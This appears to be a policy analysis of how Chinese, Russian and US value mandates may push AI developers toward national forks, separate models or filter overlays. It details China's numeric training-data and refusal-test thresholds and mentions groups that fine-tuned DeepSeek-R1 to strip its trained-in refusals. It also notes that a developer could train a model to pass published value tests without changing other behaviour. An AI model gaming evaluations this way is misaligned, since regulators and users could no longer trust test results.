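# Will national value requirements split frontier AI models into national versions?

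## Three ways to make a model follow national rules

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write from a great deal of text. People use such models, mostly through chatbots like ChatGPT, to look things up, draft letters and ask about politics. A few companies, mainly American and Chinese, make the most capable models and offer them across borders. Governments have begun to impose *value mandates*, which are requirements, set by law or purchasing rule, about what a model may say or which values it must reflect. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) note in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* that China requires generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". Other states want different things, and a company that sells everywhere may find that no single set of answers satisfies all of them.

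Developers can train a separate model for the country, retrain a copy of an existing model, or leave the existing model unchanged and apply national rules outside it. How much each approach can achieve depends on how a chatbot produces its answers.

### From training data to the app

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean text from across the internet, removing duplicates and material they consider harmful. In *pretraining*, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training*, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on sample answers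 (*fine-tuning*) or rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This stage takes far less computing and much more human labour.

After that, the developer builds a product around the finished model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The product usually includes standing instructions (text the developer places before every conversation) and filters that check inputs and outputs. Unlike post-training, standing instructions and filters don't change the model's weights.

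Suppose a government has banned a political movement, and a user in that country asks a chatbot what the movement wanted and why the government banned it.

The training data may determine the model's answer without any instruction from anyone. If censors cleared the movement's own writings from the web years ago, the model will have learned mostly the official account. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics prohibited in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, but not in Traditional Chinese. Developers can also select training data to counter censorship. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on a multilingual European model, describes how the developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the pretraining text. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses alternative views on certain topics, so text from the Russian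 web leans towards a single, state-endorsed view.

Post-training can teach the model to refuse the question, change the subject or recite the government's position. Fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing it as a removable filter on a neutral core. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 closely matches the example. Its weights are open, meaning anyone may download and run them. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked the model, outside the company's app, about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement. R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and declared that Taiwan had always been part of China. Because the app was not involved, the behaviour had to come from the weights.

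A standing instruction could produce much the same answer without training. The developer tells the model not to discuss banned organisations, but only when it serves users in that country. A filter is cruder, using a separate program to block any question or draft reply that contains the movement's name. Lin writes that DeepSeek's official app has such filters on its servers, which interrupt or overwrite replies about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The app can also limit which web pages the model can consult, or attach a notice to the answer.

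The user may see the same refusal whichever method is used, but the method affects who else is restricted. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the provider's own software applies only to that provider's service, whereas a restriction in the weights comes with every copy that others download and adapt. A rule written for one country can therefore reach users in another country whose government never asked for it.

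### Separate models, forks, overlays and withdrawal

A *separately trained model* is one that its developers pretrain from scratch, without starting from anyone else's weights. They control every step from the choice of text onwards, but they also bear the full cost, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Russia's GigaChat is a national model of this kind, though not at that scale. According to *GigaChat Family* (2025), its developers pretrained it specifically for Russian and also combined this method with another by putting a censorship filter in the interface through which other programs reach it.

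A *fork* is a copy of an existing model, the *base model*, whose weights someone has trained further for one country. In a *vendor-held fork*, the base model's developer makes and runs the national version, so the developer keeps the weights and can correct the fork or shut it down. OpenAI's version for the United Arab Emirates, which a later section examines, would be a vendor-held fork if OpenAI changed the weights to make it. In an *independent fork*, someone other than the developer trains an open-weight model further. The Thai company SCBX made Typhoon-Llama3 this way and the research centre AI Sweden made Nordic-Llama3, both from Llama 3, a model by the American company Meta. The original developer has little control over such a fork after releasing the weights.

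Independent forks can remove national rules as well as add them. Lin describes groups that fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers it used to suppress, and others that edited the weights most associated with censorship. Both reported that the model refused fewer political questions and that its other abilities stayed largely intact.

An *overlay* applies national rules through standing instructions, filters or notices to users, without changing the model's weights. It is the easiest of the three methods to turn on for one country and off for another. It works only where the provider controls the service, because anyone who runs the weights at home gets the model without the overlay.

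A fourth outcome is that the country gets no version at all. The company may decide that compliance costs too much and leave, or the government may shut the product out. The company's home government can also cut off access. In June 2026 the United States ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Access returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. The order restricted who could use the models, not their output, but other governments could still see in it the risk of depending on foreign models.

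### What governments mean by sovereign AI

Many governments apparently reacted to the US export crackdown on Anthropic by pursuing *sovereign AI*, which means trying to control the AI they depend on. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, described the reaction as worldwide. Sovereign AI is easy to confuse with a value mandate, but a government that fears losing access to a foreign model wants one it can keep running, and may not care how that model describes a banned movement.

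The phrase also covers many other aims. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) calls the concept "systematically underspecified". Chile and Taiwan are investing in homegrown open-source models for cultural autonomy. France and Brazil are building their capacity to regulate, and Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to spend on growth and national security. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that countries combine domestic and foreign parts, and proposes the term "partial sovereignty".

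Companies that advertise "AI sovereignty" mostly sell hardware and data storage. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and smaller firms. Nvidia offers governments complete data centres. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their data. Most of the smaller firms' products depend on foreign technology. A country could buy all of these products and still run a model that answers political questions exactly as it does elsewhere.

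*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from political science to sort states' aims. States may want to control the data that crosses their borders, strengthen their authority and economy at home, keep outside powers from dominating the nation's language and culture, or win recognition through alliances. Only the aim of resisting outside domination comes close to a value mandate. The paper's example is Dokdo, a territory that South Korea regards as its own. OpenAI's GPT-4 described Dokdo's ownership as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which helped prompt Korean efforts to build models that would give the national account. But paying for such a model is a milder step than requiring every model on the market to give that account.

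Language is a separate matter again. Better Thai or Norwegian does not commit a model to any government's position.

Researchers have not agreed on what a sovereign language model is. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety*, reviewed academic papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews and found "no universally accepted definition". Under their working definition, a sovereign model comes mainly from domestic companies or institutions, typically with ties to national plans or public money. Its training data is local or chosen to reflect the country's languages, culture and values, and it is presented, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. HyperClovaX, which the Korean company Naver trained mainly on Korean text, meets this definition. So do Typhoon-Llama3 and Nordic-Llama3,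 although both are forks of an American model. Calling a model "sovereign" therefore doesn't establish which path a country has taken.

Domestic ownership also does not show what a model will say. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), a study based on votes in the United Nations General Assembly, found that a domestic firm's model may not share the government's international position. It concludes that sovereignty "cannot be inferred from ownership alone".

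### What would count as evidence for each path

The makers of a national model can release their training records as evidence that they trained it separately. The South Korean start-up Upstage had won a place in a government project with a model it described as built from scratch. In January 2026, the head of another firm publicly alleged that the model derived from a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air, because certain weights looked alike. Upstage's chief executive responded by releasing training logs and intermediate copies of the model. According to Digital Today, he said the weights in question made up about 0.0004 percent of the total and tend to look similar even in unrelated models. He also said that a developer can claim to have started from scratch after borrowing ideas about a model's design, but not after reusing trained weights.

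Outsiders can test such claims when the weights are open. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, offer a method that needs nothing else. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, and in each block they multiply the weight matrices together to obtain one square matrix, M, with d rows. Training pushes M towards a multiple of the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) in every model, related or not, so that part says nothing about ancestry. They subtract it:

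R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

where tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. The remainder, R, is peculiar to one training history. They then measure how closely the remainders of two models point in the same direction and average the result over all blocks. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

On small test models, the score separated descendants from non-descendants without error. In a trial on public models related in design to Meta's Llama 2, it correctly identified three as descendants and seven as sharing only the architecture. The seven included versions of the Chinese models Baichuan, InternLM and Yi. The method compares only models of the same dimensions and cannot tell which model is the parent and which is the child. Similar behaviour is poor evidence of a fork because developers can train a new model to imitate an older one's answers, a technique called *distillation*.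 If the new model began with fresh weights, it is not a descendant.

Telling a change in the weights from an overlay is harder. Noels and colleagues propose looking at the form of the refusal. An error message, or the same stock sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests an outside filter, while varied wording suggests fine-tuning. This is a useful first clue, but varied wording does not rule out an overlay, because a standing instruction can also lead a model to refuse in its own words. Running the weights without the provider's app, as in the R1 study, gives much stronger evidence, but it does not show that R1 is a fork. To show that, an investigator needs a base model to compare it with. Outsiders can do none of this with closed models, where the boundary between weights and filters is, in Lin's phrase, "empirically opaque", so the evidence has to come from the developer.

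Withdrawal is the simplest outcome to observe. Its reason may take a document to establish, as the American order of June 2026 did.

A simpler method is to put the same questions to a Chinese and an American model. This shows how the answers users get differ, but not whether a mandate caused the difference, because the two models also differ in training text, design and the choices of their developers. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to their own data. They measured how much more often models refuse political requests than other harmful requests of similar severity. This gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the Chinese models than for the American ones, but the difference disappeared when they excluded two of the four American models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

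The choice of questions can also mislead. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China, so refusing them is weak evidence of the influence of Chinese rules.

A better test keeps the model fixed and changes one thing in the question. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. If the model refuses only the Chinese version, general caution cannot explain the refusal. As they acknowledge, the experiment does not show why the model treats China differently. The developer may have been obeying the law or guessing what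 officials would want, or the model may have learned the behavior from its training text. Showing that a mandate was the cause requires further evidence, such as a developer's statement that it changed the model to comply, or a change that appears when the rule takes effect and only in that country's version.

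## What China's rules require of training data, models and services

China's value requirements are unusually specific. Its standards bodies have set numerical limits for a model's training text, its replies and the app built around it. A developer can use those limits to work out, at least in theory, which of the three paths would satisfy a Chinese regulator.

### The Interim Measures and the filing system

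Seven Chinese ministries and agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) on July 10, 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the core socialist values. It bans content that incites people to subvert the state or split the country, harms the national image, undermines social stability, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. Developers elsewhere already try to keep terrorist propaganda out of their models, but the ban on harming the national image goes much further because it could cover accurate criticism of the government.

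The Measures regulate services rather than models themselves. Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun (解 and 赵, 2023). Chinese rules were already limiting access to foreign models before the Measures took effect on August 15, 2023. On July 31, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. It told the developers they lacked the licences needed to operate in China, and cited earlier rules on synthetic media.

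*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, sets out two procedures. For a full *filing*, the provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The provincial office passes the application to the national office, and the CAC then publishes the service's filing number. An app that directly calls a model already on file needs only a *registration* with the local office.

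By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the latest CAC notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated November 20. At the end of 2025 the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations have therefore more than doubled in ten months, while filings have grown by about two-thirds. The difference in growth has widened recently. New filings rose only from 124 in July and August to 133 in September and October, while new registrations rose from 133 to 224, based on the earlier count in 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). More companies are apparently connecting their apps to a model that someone else has filed.

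These totals don't show how many Chinese models have separate origins, because the CAC counts services, and a service on its list could run on a fork.

### Limits on training data

The detailed requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard issued in April 2025 and in effect since November 1 of that year. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation. The drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several companies that have to meet the standard, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

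Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern the core socialist values and closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights, such as privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical or financial services. The standard treats training content with any of the first 29 risks as "illegal and unhealthy information".

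Before collecting text from a source, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider must check again, with the same limit. A source can be a whole web domain, so if a newspaper's political coverage put it over the limit, the provider would also have to exclude its sports reports and recipes.

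Providers then filter everything that remains, using keywords, classification software and human checks. Appendix B describes how to test the filtered data. Human reviewers sample at least 4,000 items of each kind of data (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software then checks at least 10 percent of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

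The standard also requires providers to combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but it gives no ratio. CSET's translator notes that "foreign" means anything from outside the mainland, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A provider that uses no foreign data passes this check automatically, but one that uses only foreign data does not.

In February 2024, the committee behind the standard released an earlier document, TC260-003, that barred providers from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies (translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). The 2025 standard has no such clause, so a developer may now be able to use a blocked page if the page and its source pass the other checks.

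A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers record-keeping. Its 2024 draft, which appears in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), required providers to label every training sample with its origin, down to the web address, and to record which samples contained risky content. Providers that trained on text from another AI model had to record that model's version and the date, then filter the text. The draft thus did not rule out distillation from a foreign model. China adopted the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy by that November, so the final rules may differ. Another companion standard, GB/T 45674, covers the people who label training data. Under the main standard, these workers must pass an assessment, and a second person must approve every label they produce for safety training.

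These requirements apply to pretraining data as well as fine-tuning data, because the main standard defines training data to include both. This creates a difficulty for independent forks, because a company that retrains someone else's open-weight model can document its own fine-tuning data but seldom has records of the original developer's pretraining data. The standard has no separate rule for this situation.

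### Whether an overlay can pass the model tests

At least 90 percent of the model's output must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as "original content that is directly output by the model", without further processing, so testers measure the 90 percent before any output filter acts. An overlay that filters replies therefore doesn't help a developer meet this requirement, even if it would catch every bad reply.

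The February 2024 document contained the same definition, almost a year before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Testing unfiltered output gives developers a reason to build the restrictions into the weights, where Naseh and colleagues found R1's restrictions. This does not prove that DeepSeek put them there because of the test.

Standing instructions are a harder case. The standard does not mention them, and they take effect before the model writes anything, so the reply is arguably still its direct, unprocessed output. Without contradicting the published wording, a developer could argue that testers should examine the model together with its Chinese instructions, and a regulator could insist on testing it without them.

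Appendix B calls for a test bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the socialist-values and discrimination groups and at least 20 on each of the other risks. People and software each judge the replies to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90 percent of the replies must pass each review.

A foreign model could pass this test without any adaptation. Three of the listed risks depend most heavily on the Chinese state's view of itself: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. With the minimum of 50 questions each, they would account for 150 questions in a bank of 2,000, or 7.5 percent. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 75 of them. A model that failed all 75 and nothing else would score about 92.5 percent and pass. A regulator that wrote its own questions could ask more about these subjects.

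The refusal test is harder to pass. The standard requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer everything else. Appendix B provides for two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

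The bank of questions a model should refuse must include at least 20 on each of the same three risks. In a bank of 500, those 60 questions make up 12 percent, so a sample of 300 would include about 36 of them. A foreign model that answered all of these could refuse at most 88 percent of the sample, well short of the pass mark. With these minimums, an unadapted model could pass the 90 percent test and still fail the refusal test.

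The other bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't easily block every question about Chinese politics. A filter that stopped any message naming the Communist Party would probably refuse too many of these questions. The model has to answer ordinary questions about Chinese history while avoiding the listed risks, which pushes developers towards giving an officially acceptable account instead of refusing. The audits in a later section measure how often Chinese models refuse in practice.

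It is less clear whether providers may use filters to pass the refusal test. Appendix B refers to the "model's refusal rate", which suggests that testers should examine the model alone. But the definition that excludes processed output applies only to generated content, and the model does not generate a filter's stock refusal. On that reading, a filter overlay might pass.

Another clause favours retraining. When monitoring reveals a safety problem in a running service, the provider must improve the model through targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired answers) "and other methods". A provider that never changes its weights would have to rely on its fix counting as one of the "other methods".

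### Keyword lists, monitors and phones

A developer that builds every restriction into the weights still needs an overlay because, according to CSET's translation, providers must screen what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. They can screen with keywords, classification software or other means. The 2024 document set the limit for suspension at three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, providers set their own limit and announce it.

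The keyword list should contain at least 10,000 terms, including at least 200 for each of the eight socialist-values risks. Providers should update the list at least once a week and the question banks at least once a month. They must also employ monitors, whose duties include tracking changes in national policy. Weekly updates are much more practical for a list than for a model, because a provider can add a name to the list the day a scandal breaks, while retraining takes longer and a major update requires a new safety assessment.

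Some models run directly on phones, where the filters on a provider's servers can't check their output. The standard therefore requires an on-device module that checks the output against a keyword list and keeps a log. The phone must fetch new keywords when it goes online, and users must first activate the service through official channels. These rules are an attempt to extend an overlay to models that run on phones.

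### Building on someone else's model

The 2024 document required any provider that built its service on a third party's model to use one already on file with the regulator. That would have ruled out building a Chinese app on an unfiled American model, whether open-weight or not. The 2025 standard contains no such clause.

The CAC keeps the restriction in its registration procedure, which is open only to apps that directly call a filed model. It tells operators of live apps to display the model's name and its filing or launch number. According to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, written for companies entering the Chinese market, a foreign company that builds its app on a filed model "likely only has to complete" registration.

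The published rules don't settle whether a company can retrain an unfiled foreign model and then apply for full filing as the provider of a new one. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form on which the university's staff report their AI projects, is a small clue. Staff who have fine-tuned an existing model must state whether it is domestic or foreign, whether they got it through a commercial deal or as free open-source software, and whether anyone has filed it. The university evidently expects some projects to use foreign or unfiled models. But the form is the university's own and also covers research projects that never reach the public, so it does not show what the CAC would accept.

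### A foreign developer tries each path

An American company that wants to offer its chatbot to the public in mainland China could put an overlay around its global model, retrain a copy, train a new model for China, or keep its app and run a filed Chinese model inside it. The table compares each option with the rules, assuming that the CAC applies the standard as written.

| Rule | Overlay on the global model | Vendor-held fork | Separately trained model | Filed Chinese model in the app |
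|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Probably fails | Probably fails | Can pass | The model's developer deals with it |
| 90 percent of output clean | Could pass, but output filters don't help | Can pass | Can pass | The model's developer deals with it |
| Refusal rates | Unclear | Can pass | Can pass | The model's developer deals with it |
| Keywords and monitors | Can pass | Can pass, with an overlay | Can pass, with an overlay | The company still needs them |
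| Procedure | Full filing | Full filing | Full filing | Registration |

The overlay does better on the model tests than you might expect from the 90 percent rule, but the training data is a greater weakness. A global model learns from a vast number of websites, probably including foreign newspapers and Taiwanese forums that exceed the 5 percent limit by Chinese definitions. Copyright infringement also counts towards that limit. The company should also have sampled each source before collecting from it, which it can't do now.

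The fork has the same weakness as the overlay. Retraining a copy can teach it to refuse the right questions, but doesn't remove anything from the original's pretraining data. If the CAC inspects foreign models' pretraining data strictly, both fail and the company needs a separate model. If it looks mainly at how the model behaves, a fork is enough, and the company avoids the cost of training a new one.

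A Chinese company that made the fork from open weights would face the same problem and would have less paperwork to show. The 2024 clause on third-party models would also be an obstacle if officials still follow it.

Training a separate model for China meets every rule by design, because the company can choose its sources with the limits in mind. Running a filed Chinese model is far cheaper, but the company's own model then never enters the country, and users get a Chinese model under a foreign brand. Apple has taken a similar course, though it went through full filing. "Apple Intelligence" was among seven on-device phone services on the regulator's list in July 2026 (张, 2026, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*), and Alibaba's models had been cleared for use in it by October (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*).

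### How firmly the rules bind

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. The Chinese original, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), also labels both appendices as informative. The 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent limit on output are in the main text. The 96 and 98 percent spot checks, the refusal rates and the sizes of the keyword lists and question banks appear only in Appendix B. The 2024 document had all of these in its main text, although it only recommended the sizes.

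Filing gives the standard much of its practical force. Its drafters say it supports filing and registration, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. Under the 2024 document, which describes the kind of assessment that filing involves, a company could test itself or hire an outside assessor. If it tested itself, at least three responsible people had to sign the report, including its legal representative, though fewer could sign if one person held two of the roles. The company had to explain why it failed any rule. It could also show that another measure achieved the same effect, which might have allowed a company to pass by using an overlay. A company that met only some of the rules was rated "partially met", and the document does not state whether that was enough for filing.

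Companies that test their own models also write the test questions, and can make them easy. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese AI companies. Each major update should bring another round of tests.

Chinese authorities do act against products, however. By July 2026, the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. These totals are evidence that the regulator polices apps, which is much easier than inspecting the data behind a model. They don't show how many of the products broke political rules or what the authorities did about their training data.

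China has continued to issue new rules. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, another overview from Han Kun, trace the system from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 measures on human-like AI services and consider it largely complete. The CAC and four other departments announced the 2026 measures on April 10. According to gmt8press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), the measures require providers to protect security from deployment to shutdown and bar them from passing users' conversations to third parties. The measures took effect in July, and one human-like AI service completed filing in September or October. Also in July, the state planning agency promised faster work on a general AI law, which could replace some of these rules.

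The Interim Measures exempt Chinese developers that only do research or serve only customers outside mainland China, including in Hong Kong. A developer that wants users both on the mainland and abroad can maintain two sets of weights, one of them free of Chinese restrictions, or save money by releasing the restricted weights to users abroad too.

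## What other countries' laws and purchasing rules require

China's rules limit what a model may learn and say. A law Russia passed in July 2026 instead classifies large AI models by who made them and what they started from, and offers privileges to developers that qualify. Its two categories amount to a separately trained model and an independent fork.

### Russia's sovereign and national models

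The Russian act covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives GigaChat and YandexGPT as Russian examples and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as foreign ones.

A *sovereign* model must come from a Russian company that controls every stage of its development and can reproduce the whole process, including training. According to a summary by the law firm Denuo, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company must also be able to reproduce the "matrix of initial coefficients", apparently the weights with which training began. A developer that started from another company's trained weights could hardly reproduce them, so the category in effect requires separate training.

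A *national* model may contain foreign components, including whole foundation models, if their makers released them under an open-source licence. Denuo names the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as common choices. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a company that builds on an existing model can count as the model's developer if it determines and modifies the model's essential characteristics itself. Draft rules from November would also require that it be able to open and change the parameters without anyone's consent. A Russian company that adds its own instructions and filters to ChatGPT would get neither status, because OpenAI keeps the weights.

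Both categories have three further conditions. The Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality, must control more than half the votes in the company. Data centres in Russia, owned by Russian companies, must process users' requests and store the data. The model must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. Only this check is a value mandate, while the ownership and location rules are sovereign AI requirements.

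An industry source told the news outlet RBC that the state bank Sberbank's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and Yandex's met those for a national one, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*. This is consistent with documentation quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), in which Yandex says it began training its Alice model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Yandex says this took about a tenth of the time that training from random weights would have taken.

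### From the March draft to the signed act

Russia's digital ministry opened a consultation on a much stricter bill on March 18, 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*. www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026) reported that the draft would require sovereign and national models to be created entirely in Russia, by Russian citizens and companies, from Russian data. The authorities planned a third category, "trusted" models, for government systems and critical infrastructure. The draft would also ban cross-border AI services.

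Companies objected that no existing Russian model would qualify as sovereign, because all of them used foreign components and open datasets. Experts told the newspaper Izvestia that many Russian services ran on foreign open-weight models and that a ban would have shut down working products. A presidential council on civil law complained that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code.

The government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13. It dropped the trusted category, the cross-border ban, and the requirements for Russian data and Russian citizens. The new version reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on June 25, and the Duma passed it on July 8. The president then signed it, and the official legal portal published it on July 26, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

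Of these changes, the loss of the data requirement matters most for the choice between national versions, because that requirement would have dictated what a model learned from. Under the signed act, the state decides who may hold each status and judges the model's answers, but the developer chooses the training text. President Vladimir Putin has said that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly suggests those values to people, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The act nevertheless lets a national model start from weights that foreigners trained on text they chose.

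Foreign models remain legal in Russia, and the deputy prime minister responsible, Dmitry Grigorenko, has said that businesses may keep choosing their own technology. The act took effect on September 1, 2026, but several provisions start only on March 1, 2027. From that day, the government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The bill's explanatory note mentions sensitive areas such as government information systems, though Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list could grow.

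Systems that use a large model already in operation on March 1, 2027 are exempt from this restriction until September 1, 2032, provided they process and store their data in Russia. A ministry that runs DeepSeek on its own servers would thus have five and a half years to replace it, while one that sends its questions to a chatbot abroad would get no grace period. Private users who send personal data to a foreign chatbot may have to report this to the regulator as a cross-border transfer under the separate law on personal data.

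### How Russia plans to test for traditional values

The government has not yet issued the checking procedure. *Нейросети сдадут экзамен на верность традиционным ценностям* (Litvinov, November 30, 2026) described draft decrees that the digital ministry had put out for public comment. The decrees would take effect on March 1, 2027.

In August, officials and companies agreed that several independent laboratories could do the testing, according to CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The November draft instead assigns it to one body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with federal funding. BFM's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) explains that the check is voluntary, but passing it gives access to state support and public contracts.

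A developer that applies must disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters and confirm that its servers are in Russia. It must also give the institute unrestricted access to the model's API, the interface that other programs use to send it questions. The institute has up to 15 working days to test the model on a set of tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as graders. The security service (FSB) and the agency for technical and export control (FSTEC) review the application separately, and a government commission makes the final decision.

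The values come from a 2022 presidential decree, which includes patriotism, strong families, historical memory, mercy and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Few developers would know how to train a model to follow the last of these, so in practice the tasks and reference answers will define the requirements. A government subcommittee has to approve both.

The institute would publish the tasks and change them at most once a year so that developers can prepare. This makes the rules more predictable but the result less informative, because a developer could train its model to pass the published tasks without changing how it answers any other question.

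The Russian test is also more lenient on overlays than China's, which measures output before any filter acts. The Russian institute would see only what the API returns, so it could not tell whether a good answer came from the weights or from a standing instruction. Filters are less clear-cut because the draft requires access without limits on the content of requests. A filter that blocks certain questions might break that rule, while one that rewrites bad replies might not. Sberbank may be among the first developers affected, since its GigaChat API has a censorship filter. None of this helps a developer that doesn't control the weights, because it cannot get either status.

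The draft also requires developers to train a sovereign model on a computing cluster capable of at least four exaflops, or four quintillion operations a second, and a national model on one capable of at least one exaflop. Fine-tuning an open-weight model can take far less computing power, so a small company might make the kind of fork the draft describes and still not qualify.

### American purchasing rules

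The US federal government has set value requirements only for models that its own agencies buy. The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 23, 2025, allows agencies to buy a language model only if it was "developed in accordance with" two principles.

The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, forbids a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

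The order requires neutrality but singles out one set of ideas as a threat to it. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which is clearly a matter of accuracy. But it also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts models should not incorporate. Researchers study both, so a vendor has to guess whether a summary of their findings counts as scientific inquiry or dogma.

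*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 11, 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the order. Before buying a model, an agency must request the developer's acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report biased answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. Most large developers already publish such documents.

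An agency that wants more assurance may require the vendor to explain what it did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, disclose its standing instructions and filters, and supply the results of tests for political bias. Agencies may also ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulation. A company that had adapted its global model to Chinese rules would have to say so. The memo does not make such changes grounds for rejection.

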